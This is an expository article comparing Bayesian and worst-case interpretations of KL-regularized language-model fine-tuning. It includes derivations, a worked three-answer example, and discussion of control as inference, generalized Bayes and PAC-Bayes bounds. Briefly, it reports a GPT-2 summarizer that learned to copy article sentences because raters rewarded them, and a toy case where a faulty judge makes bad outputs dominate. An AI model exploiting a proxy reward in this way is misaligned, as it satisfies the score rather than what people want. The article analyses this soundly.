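# Bayesian and worst-case readings of KL-regularized fine-tuning

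## The training objective and its exact solution

KL-regularized fine-tuning is a standard method for adjusting a language model after its initial training. The developer chooses a numerical score for the model's answers and trains the model to maximize that score minus a penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting version. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. The method has an undisputed exact solution, but the interpretation of that solution is less settled. On the Bayesian reading, the starting model is a prior, and training updates it on evidence from the score. On the worst-case reading, the penalty protects against an adversary who may have altered the score.

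### Output distributions and rewards

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model's output distribution for a prompt consists of the probabilities of all possible answers, and fine-tuning changes these probabilities.

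In reward-based fine-tuning, a function assigns each answer a number, called the reward, and training shifts probability towards answers with high rewards. In an early demonstration, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They showed people four possible continuations of a passage from a book and asked which was the most "positive and happy" or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. They used about 5,000 such choices per task to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which continuation people will pick, and then trained GPT-2 to score well on it. In both tasks, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's at least 86% of the time. This procedure became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward can also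 come from a program, such as one that checks answers to mathematics problems.

Training maximizes a proxy reward, which may differ from the true reward, the score that would express what people want. For example, in the same experiments, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles. The model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, and human raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The model had learned to produce what the raters rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers meant by a good summary.

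### Why training includes a penalty

If training maximized the reward alone, the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or spread it over several if they tied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and stresses that a faulty reward is not the cause. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, few people would want a model that could only write one thing. In practice, the collapse produces repetitive and less fluent text, which researchers have observed in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

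Another reason for the penalty is that the reward may be faulty. A reward model learns from answers that resemble the starting model's own, so its scores become less reliable as the tuned model's text moves away from them. Ziegler and colleagues cite this as one purpose of their penalty. Their raters judged style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, which the reward left out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes the reference distribution as both a language prior and a trust region, meaning a zone within which the optimizer may safely move.

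Wanting to keep a model varied makes sense even if the reward is perfect, but wanting to stay where the scores are reliable makes sense only if the reward is imperfect. Much of the later disagreement comes from this difference between the two motives.

### The KL divergence and the objective

Write π0 for the reference model, the model that fine-tuning starts from and is penalized for leaving, and π for any candidate to replace it. For a given prompt, the KL divergence between them is

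KL(π, π0) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π0(y)],

where the sum runs over all answers y. In words: draw answers from the new model, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under the new model than under the reference, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Alquier (2021) states in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The whole solution depends on this one property. The divergence becomes infinite if π gives any probability to an answer that π0 rules out. Practitioners often call it "KL distance", but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it is not a true distance. Swapping the two models generally changes the value.

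Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats in their sentiment task, where each continuation was 24 tokens long. At that divergence, a typical continuation from the tuned model is about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the reference. This averages roughly 0.4 nats per token, or a factor of 1.5 for each token.

The training objective is the expected reward minus the divergence times a weight β:

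J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π, π0).

Here E_π[r] is the average reward of answers drawn from π, and β is the penalty strength. A large β keeps the model near the reference. Korbak and colleagues describe β as setting how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have a standard deviation of one under the reference model and used β = 0.1 for news summaries, so one standard deviation of extra reward could offset the penalty for ten nats of divergence. For summaries of Reddit posts they used 0.03. In the style tasks they adjusted β during the run to reach a chosen divergence, because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences.

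Most RLHF implementations use a penalty of this kind, though some recent training pipelines drop it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, identify J as the objective behind two widely used methods. These are RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the model in small steps on its own sampled answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the model to human comparisons without training a separate reward model. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, notes that the objective has the same form whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a correctness check. Fan also cautions that many practical algorithms optimize only an approximation of J. A real training run may therefore not reach J's exact solution.

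### Deriving the optimum

The solution takes a few lines of algebra and no calculus. Both terms of J are averages over π, so they combine into one sum. Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) puts the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = β Σ π(y) log [π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].

The numerator π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) is positive wherever π0 is, but over all answers it does not usually add up to one. Call its total Z:

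Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z turns the numerator into a proper probability distribution, the tilted distribution:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now replace the numerator in J by Z π*(y). The factor Z comes out of the logarithm as a constant, and what remains is a KL divergence with its sign reversed:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best model, and its score on the objective is β log Z. Zhang (2026) states the result in this form in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Fan reaches the same answer with a Lagrange multiplier, which takes longer but shows that, at the optimum, r(y) − β log[π*(y)/π0(y)], the reward of an answer minus its share of the penalty, equals β log Z for every answer.

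The rewritten objective shows that any model π scores exactly β KL(π, π*) below the maximum, so maximizing penalized reward is the same as minimizing divergence from the target π*. The penalty itself uses a different divergence, measured from the starting model.

The equation J(π*) = β log Z also has a long history outside machine learning. Written out, it is

β log E_π0[exp(r/β)] = max over π of { E_π[r] − β KL(π, π0) }.

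This is the Gibbs variational identity, which many authors also name after Donsker and Varadhan. Strictly, the names belong to two faces of one fact. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) uses Donsker and Varadhan's name for the dual form, which expresses the divergence itself as a maximum, this time over functions g:

KL(π, π0) = max over g of { E_π[g] − log E_π0[exp(g)] }.

The dual form can be read as involving an imagined adversary, because a function of the answers can represent a change to the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the Gibbs form and the tilted optimum from the non-negativity of the KL divergence alone and traces their repeated discovery. Statistical physicists know π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 independently arrived at the same exponential form in control theory, as did Ziebart in 2010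 in reinforcement learning. In Dymetman's account, the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Statisticians call the same object a Gibbs posterior, a name that suggests the Bayesian reading.

### A three-answer example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3.

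With β = 1, each probability is multiplied by the exponential of its answer's reward. A keeps its weight of 0.70, B rises to 0.29 × 2.718 ≈ 0.788, and C rises to 0.01 × 20.09 ≈ 0.201. These weights add up to Z ≈ 1.689, so β log Z ≈ 0.524, and dividing them by Z gives π* ≈ (0.414, 0.467, 0.119). The balance condition can be checked by subtracting each answer's penalty from its reward. C has a reward of 3, but its probability has grown almost twelvefold, so its penalty is about 2.476 and the difference is 0.524. A has a reward of 0 and has become less probable, so its penalty is about −0.524 and the difference is again 0.524.

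Other choices score lower. Leaving the reference model unchanged scores 0.32, its average reward with no penalty. Putting all the probability on C gets the full reward of 3 but has a KL penalty of log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats, for a score of about −1.61.

Halving β changes the picture a good deal:

| | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL(π*, π0), nats | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 | |
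| β = 10 | 0.677 | 0.310 | 0.013 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.334 |
| β = 1 | 0.414 | 0.467 | 0.119 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.524 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.312 | 0.587 | 2.07 | 2.21 | 0.964 |
| β = 0.25 | under 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 2.98 | 4.51 | 1.851 |

At β = 0.5, answer C, which the reference model gave 1% of the time, appears nearly 60% of the time. This is because the odds of C against A are the reference odds, 1 to 70, multiplied by exp(3/β). Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares that factor, raising it from about 20 to about 403. The odds depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to all three rewards would leave π* unchanged and raise β log Z by 5.

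The rows also show that π* approaches the reference model as β grows, and that as β shrinks towards zero, it concentrates on the highest-rewarded answer the reference model can produce. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that between these extremes, no other model has a higher expected reward than the tilted distribution at the same divergence. For any positive β, a low finite reward can make an answer very rare, but every answer the reference model can produce keeps some probability because an exponential is never zero.

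The arithmetic is the same whether C is an excellent answer that the reference model seldom produces or a bad one that the reward overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse the bad case in a similar toy model, with one good output and a group of bad ones that the reference model produces with total probability ε. A faulty judge scores the bad outputs higher than the good one by a margin γ. Their β is the inverse of the penalty strength. If β instead denotes the penalty strength, as it does here, the bad outputs together become more likely than the good one once β falls below γ / log[(1 − ε)/ε]. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 3, the threshold is about 0.65. If the true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for the bad ones, the judge's average error on the reference model's own outputs is only 0.04, so a routine check would reveal little wrong with the judge.

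Anyone can compute Z by hand for three answers, but nobody can for real text, because Z is a sum over every possible continuation. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step, so it has more than 10^112 possible continuations of just 24 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for one task by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β), but at larger divergences this required too many samples to be practical. Training therefore adjusts the model's parameters step by step towards the optimum without computing it explicitly.

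All of this holds under both readings. The Bayesian reading treats π* as a posterior and the worst-case reading treats it as the best defence against an altered reward, but both give the same values for answer C, 0.119 at β = 1 and 0.587 at β = 0.5. The readings can differ only over what those numbers mean, how they should change when the reward, the reference model or β does, and what they guarantee to a developer who has trained a model towards them.

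## The case for reading the reward as evidence

The Bayesian reading grew out of control theory, the study of how best to steer a system. Planning usually means finding the actions that will earn the most reward. Control as inference instead means assuming that the actions were optimal and inferring which actions they probably were. For a language model, fine-tuning then means updating the reference model on the assumption that its answer was good.

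### Control as inference

The idea had forerunners in which KL divergence was simply a penalty. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) let a controller set the probabilities of a system's next state directly, and penalized it for the KL divergence from the "passive dynamics", the system's uncontrolled behaviour. In the simplest example, the system is a fair coin and heads carries a penalty of 1. Forcing tails every time would incur a KL penalty of log 2, about 0.69. The best controller only biases the coin, so that heads comes up 27% of the time, for a total penalty of about 0.38. A move that the passive dynamics rule out has an infinite penalty, so the controller cannot reach its goal through a physically impossible step.

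Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the cost of a whole trajectory as a KL divergence, so that finding the best controller is the same computation as inference in a probabilistic model. One of their tasks is to move a tower of four blocks from the first of four positions to the third, shifting one block at a time. They took a model of random block moves, fixed the starting configuration, conditioned on the ordinary event that the tower ends up at position three, and computed which moves were then probable. The plan unpacks the tower until each position holds one block, then rebuilds it at the goal.

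Most tasks have no such end state to condition on, only rewards. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, the usual reference for the framework, fills the gap with an optimality variable O, which equals 1 if an action is optimal and 0 if it is not. Levine defines the probability that O = 1 as the exponential of the reward. For a language model that gives a single answer y, with penalty strength β, this becomes

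p(O = 1 | y) = exp((r(y) − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest possible reward. Subtracting it keeps the probability from exceeding one. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | O = 1) = π0(y) p(O = 1 | y) / p(O = 1).

The constant r_max cancels, and the right-hand side is the tilted distribution π*. So π* is the reference model's distribution over answers, given that the answer is optimal.

In the three-answer example at β = 1, the probabilities of being optimal are about 0.050 for A, 0.135 for B and 1 for C. Weighted by the reference probabilities, they sum to 0.084, the chance that an answer from the reference model is optimal. C contributes 0.010 of that, and 0.010/0.084 is 0.119, the same figure as before.

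Levine's own setting has many steps and an environment with chance events. If the planner uses exact inference and assumes that everything turned out well, it overestimates the probability of lucky events, and the inferred controller takes large risks as though it could influence the luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. Levine corrects it by holding the probabilities of the chance events fixed and letting only the controller's choices vary. The problem arises for an agent that searches the web or buys things, but not for a single written answer, where the only chance involved is the model's own sampling.

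### The training objective as an evidence lower bound

Computing the exact posterior requires Z, the sum over every possible answer. Variational inference, a standard technique in Bayesian statistics, avoids this sum by searching easier-to-handle distributions for the closest match to the posterior. It does this by maximizing the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the log probability of the evidence.

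The evidence here is that O = 1. Korbak and colleagues derive the bound by multiplying and dividing by the candidate model π:

log p(O = 1) = log Σ π(y) [p(O = 1 | y) π0(y) / π(y)].

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average over π. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log p(O = 1) ≥ E_π[log p(O = 1 | y)] − KL(π, π0).

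Substituting the definition of p(O = 1 | y) turns the right-hand side into (J(π) − r_max)/β, where J is the training objective. Since r_max and β are constants, maximizing J also maximizes the evidence lower bound. The bound falls short of log p(O = 1) by KL(π, π*), which is zero when π is the posterior. In the example at β = 1, log p(O = 1) is about −2.48, and the bound for the unchanged reference model is −2.68.

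The main attraction of the Bayesian reading is that the KL penalty follows from the derivation above, as the term that accounts for the prior. A developer who starts from reward maximization has to add the penalty and then justify it.

### From avoiding collapse to choosing a target

Korbak and colleagues attribute distribution collapse to treating the language model as a policy, a rule for picking the best action. They prefer to treat it as a generative model, which should represent a range of texts. On their account, the KL penalty changes the goal from finding the single best text to approximating a distribution, which explains why tuned models stay fluent and varied.

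Collapse may not always be a fault. Someone who wants a correct proof loses nothing if the model always writes the same one, and a developer who wants variety could include it in the reward. Korbak and colleagues reply that the full distribution is useful even in translation or summarization, where the user needs only one output. It lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and choose an output by comparing several samples, which often gives a better result than taking the single most probable one. This is a good reason to keep some spread, but a weaker reason to keep the reference model's spread in particular, which came from whatever text that model learned from.

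Their second argument is that the Bayesian reading separates defining the distribution a developer wants, which they call modelling, from producing samples from it, which they call inference. Bad output can then result from a wrong target, because the reward failed to capture people's preferences, or from a training run that failed to reach a good target. More training helps only in the second case.

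Korbak and colleagues also offer what they call a double dissociation argument. The term comes from neuropsychology, where researchers infer that two abilities are separate if some patients have lost only the first and others only the second. They observe that reinforcement learning without divergence minimization leads to degenerate text, while divergence minimization without reinforcement learning works well. Their example of divergence minimization alone is generative distributional control, which minimizes KL(π*, π) instead of KL(π, π*). That divergence averages over the target's answers instead of the model's own, so minimizing it is not equivalent to maximizing a reward, yet the method performs about as well as KL-regularized training. They conclude that minimizing a divergence accounts for the success, and that calling the procedure reinforcement learning merely redescribes it.

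Fan gives a newer example, reward-weighted fine-tuning, in which a developer draws answers from the reference model, weights each by exp(r/β), and trains the model to imitate the weighted answers. This method also minimizes KL(π*, π). In Fan's experiments on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, it performed about as well as standard methods.

There is fairly good evidence that divergence minimization works without reinforcement learning. The evidence that reinforcement learning fails without divergence minimization is older, from studies published between 2017 and 2021. Some developers have since dropped the KL penalty, which suggests that doing so does not always cause collapse, though algorithms such as PPO still restrain the model by moving it in small steps. The argument also favours aiming at a target distribution, but a person can aim at π* without believing that it is anybody's posterior.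 Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their reading gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β and does not yet explain why reward in RLHF runs rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

### Filtering and sampling

If the target is separate from the method, training is only one way of reaching it. The simplest alternative is filtering, or rejection sampling, in which the reference model drafts answers until one is acceptable. For a graded reward, the system can accept each draft with probability p(O = 1 | y). The accepted answers then follow π* exactly, without any change to the model's weights.

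The filter takes longer to accept a draft when the reference model rarely does well. In the three-answer example, it accepts 8.4% of drafts, or about one in twelve, at β = 1 and about one in a hundred at β = 0.25. For long texts and rewards that are hard to score well on, the wait soon becomes impractical.

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the waste by scoring answers before they are finished. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents built on models such as GPT-5.1, whose weights outsiders cannot train. They start 15 runs of the agent on the same task. A smaller model, trained on the agent's earlier runs, predicts how much reward each unfinished run will still earn. At chosen steps, the method redraws the set of runs at random, favouring those with better prospects, so it copies some and drops others. If the predictions are exact, the weighted results approach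 samples from π* as the number of runs grows.

On a benchmark of simulated science experiments, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.250 with one run, 0.616 with the best of 15 independent runs, and 0.673 with Agentic Monte Carlo. On a crafting game with GPT-5.1, Agentic Monte Carlo scored 0.790, below the 0.889 from the best of 15 independent runs. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the method discarded promising runs there, since the agent's runs were short and similar, which left the smaller model little to learn from.

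These scores show that the Bayesian reading can suggest useful algorithms, but they are little evidence of how well the method samples from π*. Each is the score of the highest-reward run in the set, so a method that searched well but matched the posterior badly could score just as high. The target also includes the environment's chance events, not only the agent's choices, which brings back the optimism that Levine corrected. This does no harm in a simulation, where the operator can keep the lucky run and discard the others, but an agent that spends real money can't discard its unlucky runs.

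### Whether any event has this likelihood

In ordinary Bayesian updating, the likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given hypothesis. This raises the question of what has been observed when a developer multiplies π0 by exp(r/β).

With a pass/fail check, the update is literal conditioning. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Let b(y) equal 1 if an answer y passes and 0 if it fails. The posterior, π0(y) b(y) divided by the reference model's pass rate, is the reference model's distribution given that the answer passed. Failing answers get probability zero, and passing answers keep their relative probabilities.

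KL-regularized training with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing only approximates conditioning on a pass, because failing answers keep some weight. If the reference model passes 20% of the time, the tilted model π* passes about 40% of the time at β = 1 and 93% at β = 0.25, and the rate approaches 100% only as β shrinks to zero. The weight left on failing answers also has a Bayesian interpretation. If a checker accepts every correct answer and mistakenly accepts a wrong one with probability exp(−1/β), which is 37% at β = 1 and 1.8% at β = 0.25, then conditioning the reference model on the checker's approval gives π* exactly. A developer who held this view would measure the checker's error rate and set β from it, instead of tuning β until the divergence looked right.

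A graded reward can also describe an event if the developer designs it that way. In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues let r be the log probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and at β = 1, π* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

A score learned from human comparisons is harder to interpret in this way. The reward model usually predicts that people will prefer answer y to answer z with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))). Winning a comparison is a real event, but its probability follows this S-shaped curve, which levels off at one, while the exponential keeps growing. If the three example rewards came from such a model, conditioning the reference model on its answer winning a comparison against a rival with B's reward would raise C's probability from 0.010 to about 0.026, whereas the exponential raises it to 0.119.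 *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), a study of exploration, adopts an S-shaped likelihood for its optimality variable and describes the exponential one as "unnormalized and unbounded", though it considers this harmless for the inference itself.

If O is an ordinary event, O = 0 should carry information too. *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference* (2024) works out the posteriors for both outcomes and finds that the one for O = 0 depends on the upper bound of the reward, which is usually unknown. The bound cancels in the posterior for O = 1. In the example, with the same answers and rewards, a non-optimal answer is never C if the bound is 3, but has about a 0.7% probability of being C if the bound is 4.

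Those who use the framework mostly accept that O is a convenience. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) and Levine both subtract a constant from the reward to keep the likelihood at or below one, and Levine adds that weighting each action by exp(r) gives the same results without O. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) calls the definition a "mathematical trick" that makes the log-likelihood equal the reward, and Fan uses the term "pseudo-likelihood". In filtering, O has a concrete meaning, which is that the filter accepted the draft. But the developer chose the acceptance rule, so this event carries no information beyond the reward. For a learned score, then, "evidence" describes the form of the update more than its source, although statisticians have separate grounds for updates of this form that do not require a likelihood.

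### What the penalty strength measures

If the reward is evidence, β should represent the strength of that evidence, as it does in the inoffensiveness example. There, halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares the probability that a text is inoffensive. The squared value is the probability that two independent judges would both clear the text if each cleared it with the original probability. At β = 0.1, training proceeds as though ten independent judges had cleared the text.

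For most rewards, no such count exists. Levine notes that the temperature, which corresponds to β, can always be absorbed into the reward, so only the ratio r/β matters. Developers often rescale their rewards for convenience, as in the early GPT-2 experiments. The meaning of β = 0.1 then depends on how widely the scores happened to vary, and the value doesn't measure how much anyone learned from them.

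Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to π*, makes the result the new reference model, and trains again with the same reward and the same β. The second run multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so the final distribution is proportional to π0 exp(2r/β), as if the developer had halved β at the start. In the example, C goes from 0.119 after one round to 0.587 after two. A Bayesian who hears the same report twice should not update the second time. Literal conditioning has this property, because filtering twice with the same pass/fail check removes nothing new, but tilting does not. The second round would be a proper update only if the score came from a new source, such as new judges, and nothing in the objective distinguishes that case from counting the same evidence twice.

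The reading also has trouble ruling anything out. Take any model π that gives positive probability to exactly the answers the reference model can produce, and define

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π0(y)].

The tilted distribution for this reward is π itself. A model that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 is thus the "posterior" for rewards of about −1.95, −1.06 and 4.38 at β = 1. DPO uses the same inversion to avoid training a separate reward model. The posterior also doesn't determine the split between prior and evidence. Levine points out that one can move any uneven prior over actions into the reward and use a uniform prior without changing the posterior.

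The claim that a trained model is a posterior therefore has almost no content until somebody fixes the reward, the reference model and β independently. Experiments can then test whether training arrives at π*. But that prediction follows from the objective alone, so confirming it would not favour the Bayesian reading over its rivals. The update also concerns answers, which leaves open whether fine-tuning changes a model's beliefs about hidden traits, such as what sort of author is writing.

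### The agent's own uncertainty

The best-known objection to control as inference comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn about an unfamiliar environment while acting in it. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the framework ignores epistemic uncertainty, meaning what the agent does not yet know.

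The paper's central example has N possible actions. The first gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. The rest give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent with many turns ahead tries the second action once, then keeps it if the reward is 2 and returns to the first if it is −2. Control as inference uses expected rewards, and the expected reward of the second action is zero. With ten actions and β = 1, it gives that action a "probability of optimality" of about 4%, although the true probability that the action is optimal is 50%.

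O'Donoghue and colleagues measured the consequences as regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. The ideal strategy has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws one possibility at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, has a regret of 2. For soft Q-learning, a standard control-as-inference algorithm, regret grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

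*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) extends the objection by defining optimality as the event that the best possible policy would reach a given state and take a given action there. Its example is a chain of states that the agent can leave at any point, with an uncertain reward of 1 or −1 at the far end and a tiny penalty for each step. Setting out makes sense only if the reward might be 1, and an agent that sets out for that reason should keep going. Soft Q-learning instead leaves with probability one half at every state, so the expected number of attempts before it reaches the end grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Agents that use the true posterior reach the end in about two attempts. Optimality can therefore be an actual event with a probability, but exp(r/β) does not reliably indicate that probability.

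O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that these algorithms perform very well where exploration is not the bottleneck. They also show that a modest change, called K-learning, restores good exploration by averaging the exponential over the rewards the agent considers possible.

The most important reply is that fine-tuning is a different problem. The objection from O'Donoghue and colleagues concerns learning in an unknown system, and they accept that control and inference are two views of the same problem when the system is known. A developer with a fixed reward function can score any answer on request, so J contains no unknown quantity and π* is its correct optimum. Exploration still matters in practice for reaching π*, because a model that trains on its own samples cannot reinforce an answer it never draws.

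This reply works for the proxy reward but does not cover uncertainty about the true reward, which anyone who reads the reward as evidence should care about. Two answers can have the same score even though one is much like thousands that people have rated and the other is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The second answer's score is weaker evidence of what people want, so a Bayesian would discount it, but π* raises the probability of both answers by the same factor.

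## What generalized Bayes and PAC-Bayes theory add

Two branches of statistics use the tilted distribution without a likelihood. In generalized Bayes, it updates beliefs using a loss, a number that measures how badly a candidate fits the data. In PAC-Bayes theory, it is the distribution with the best guarantee about performance on new data. A reward is a loss with its sign reversed, so both branches seem to support the Bayesian reading in a way that control as inference could not.

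### Updating with a loss

A likelihood requires a model of how the data arose, which a statistician may not have. Someone estimating a median income may know little about the overall distribution of incomes. But the median is the number θ with the smallest average distance |θ − x| from the incomes x in the population, so this distance can serve as a loss. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) proposes multiplying the prior probability of each θ by exp(−loss) and rescaling.

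Their argument assumes coherence, meaning that two observations should lead to the same posterior whether the statistician uses them together or one after the other. They treat the choice of a posterior as a decision that minimizes the sum of two terms, the posterior's expected loss on the data and its divergence from the prior. They prove that the divergence must be the KL divergence for updates to be coherent. Minimizing the sum then gives the exponential update, by the same algebra that gives π*. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the update is Bayes' rule.

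Exact fine-tuning is coherent in this sense, since training on two rewards in turn with the same β gives the same model as training once on their sum. But coherence does not prevent double counting, because the rule adds up all the losses it receives.

Bissiri and colleagues also allow information that has no probability model. For example, a statistician could encode an expert's remark that θ is close to zero as a loss of wθ², for some weight w. A learned reward is arguably information of this kind, so their framework justifies calling the reward evidence better than an invented optimality event does.

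The prior is harder to carry over to fine-tuning. In generalized Bayes, it expresses beliefs about an unknown quantity that has a right value. In fine-tuning the candidates are answers, so the unknown would have to be something like the best answer to the prompt. But the reference model's probability for an answer is how often it writes that answer. In the three-answer example, it writes C 1% of the time, which doesn't mean that C has a 1% chance of being best. The rewards also show that C has the highest score, yet the "posterior" at β = 1 gives C a probability of only 0.119.

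### Beliefs and decision rules

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish two things that statisticians call posteriors. A belief posterior expresses what someone should think about an unknown after seeing data. A decision posterior is a rule for choosing randomly among actions. They show that a loss-based update gives a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and any term that depends only on the data. The test is whether exp(−loss), summed over all possible data, gives the same total for every candidate value of the unknown.

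If each possible answer gets one vote from a rater, with a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, the totals are equal, so π* is a belief posterior about which answer is best. But the implied model of voting is odd. At β = 1, the rater approves the best answer with probability 0.73 and every other answer with probability 0.5, however good or bad it is. If the developer adds a fixed bonus for short answers, the totals differ and the test fails.

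When the test fails, McAlinn and Takanashi treat the prior as a baseline rule, with a penalty for departing from it. They justify using KL as the penalty by separability. If a problem splits into independent parts whose losses add, such as two unrelated prompts, the best rule for the whole should combine the best rules for the parts. Within a broad family of divergences, only KL has this property. If the score depends on how answers rank against one another, the parts interact and the argument no longer singles out KL.

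McAlinn and Takanashi also show that someone who maximizes ordinary expected utility over randomized rules has no reason to randomize except to break a tie, which is the same distribution collapse as before. Preferring a spread-out model therefore requires a preference about the distribution itself, beyond preferences about single answers. They relate such preferences to the "multiplier preferences" of the economists Hansen and Sargent, which describe a decision-maker who distrusts their own model. That connection supports the worst-case reading more than the Bayesian one.

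In ordinary Bayesian inference, the normalizing constant Z is the probability of the data, and statisticians use it to compare models. Z loses this meaning for a decision posterior. Adding a constant to the loss changes Z but not the posterior, so a developer cannot compare values of Z to judge which of two reward functions has more support.

### Setting the temperature

The coherence argument works for any weight w on the loss, where w corresponds to 1/β. A likelihood fixes w at 1, but a loss has no natural scale, so w has to be chosen. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose it without recommending one, including matching the posterior's intervals to ordinary confidence intervals, deciding how many observations the prior is worth, and making the data and prior terms equal on average before any data arrive. For a squared-error loss, a normal prior and noise of variance σ², this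 last method gives w = 1/(2σ²), the value that a normal likelihood would imply. More methods have since been proposed, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares rival methods.

Even with a likelihood, a weight of 1 can be too high if the model is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to noise, and on tails they set both to zero. The simplest curve in their model, y = 0, is the best prediction at every x. But the model assumes equal noise at every x, which the noiseless points at zero violate. As the sample grew, standard Bayes put most of its probability on increasingly complicated curves.

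Their remedy, SafeBayes, tries several weights η on the log-likelihood. For each η, it goes through the data in order, forms a posterior from the points so far, and records the expected loss on the next point for a curve drawn from that posterior. It then chooses the η with the lowest total loss. In an example with 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. The more obviously Bayesian method, which scores the posterior's averaged prediction, tends to choose a value near 1 and does not fix the problem, because an average of many curves can score well even when each curve is bad.

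A smaller η corresponds to a larger β, so in fine-tuning a misspecified reward should get less weight than its scale suggests. SafeBayes can find the right weight only because each new data point is an independent check. A developer who chose β by checking it against the proxy reward would always pick the smallest value, since expected proxy reward rises as β falls. The developer would need to check β against fresh human judgements instead. Grünwald had already proved that SafeBayes converges at good rates on a variety of problems. His experiments with van Ommen use simulated regressions, and the two leave open whether real data cause the same failure.

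### A guarantee about new data

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound limits how much worse a system may do on new data than on the data used to choose it. Its ingredients are:

- h, a predictor, such as a network with particular weights;
- L(h), its expected loss on new data, and L̂(h), its average loss on n independent samples from the same source, with every loss between 0 and 1;
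- P, the prior, a distribution over predictors that does not depend on the samples;
- Q, the posterior, any distribution over predictors, which may depend on them;
- ε, the accepted probability that the bound fails.

Alquier gives McAllester's bound in the following form. With probability at least 1 − ε, for every Q at once,

E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L̂] + √( [KL(Q, P) + log(1/ε) + (5/2) log n + 8] / (2n − 1) ).

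A bound due to Catoni adds a number λ > 0, chosen before anyone sees the samples:

E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L̂] + λ/(8n) + [KL(Q, P) + log(1/ε)] / λ.

The proof of Catoni's bound starts with a single predictor chosen in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits how far its measured loss is likely to differ from its true loss. Averaging over P preserves this limit because P does not depend on the samples. The Gibbs variational identity then extends the result from P to every Q by adding a KL(Q, P) term to the bound.

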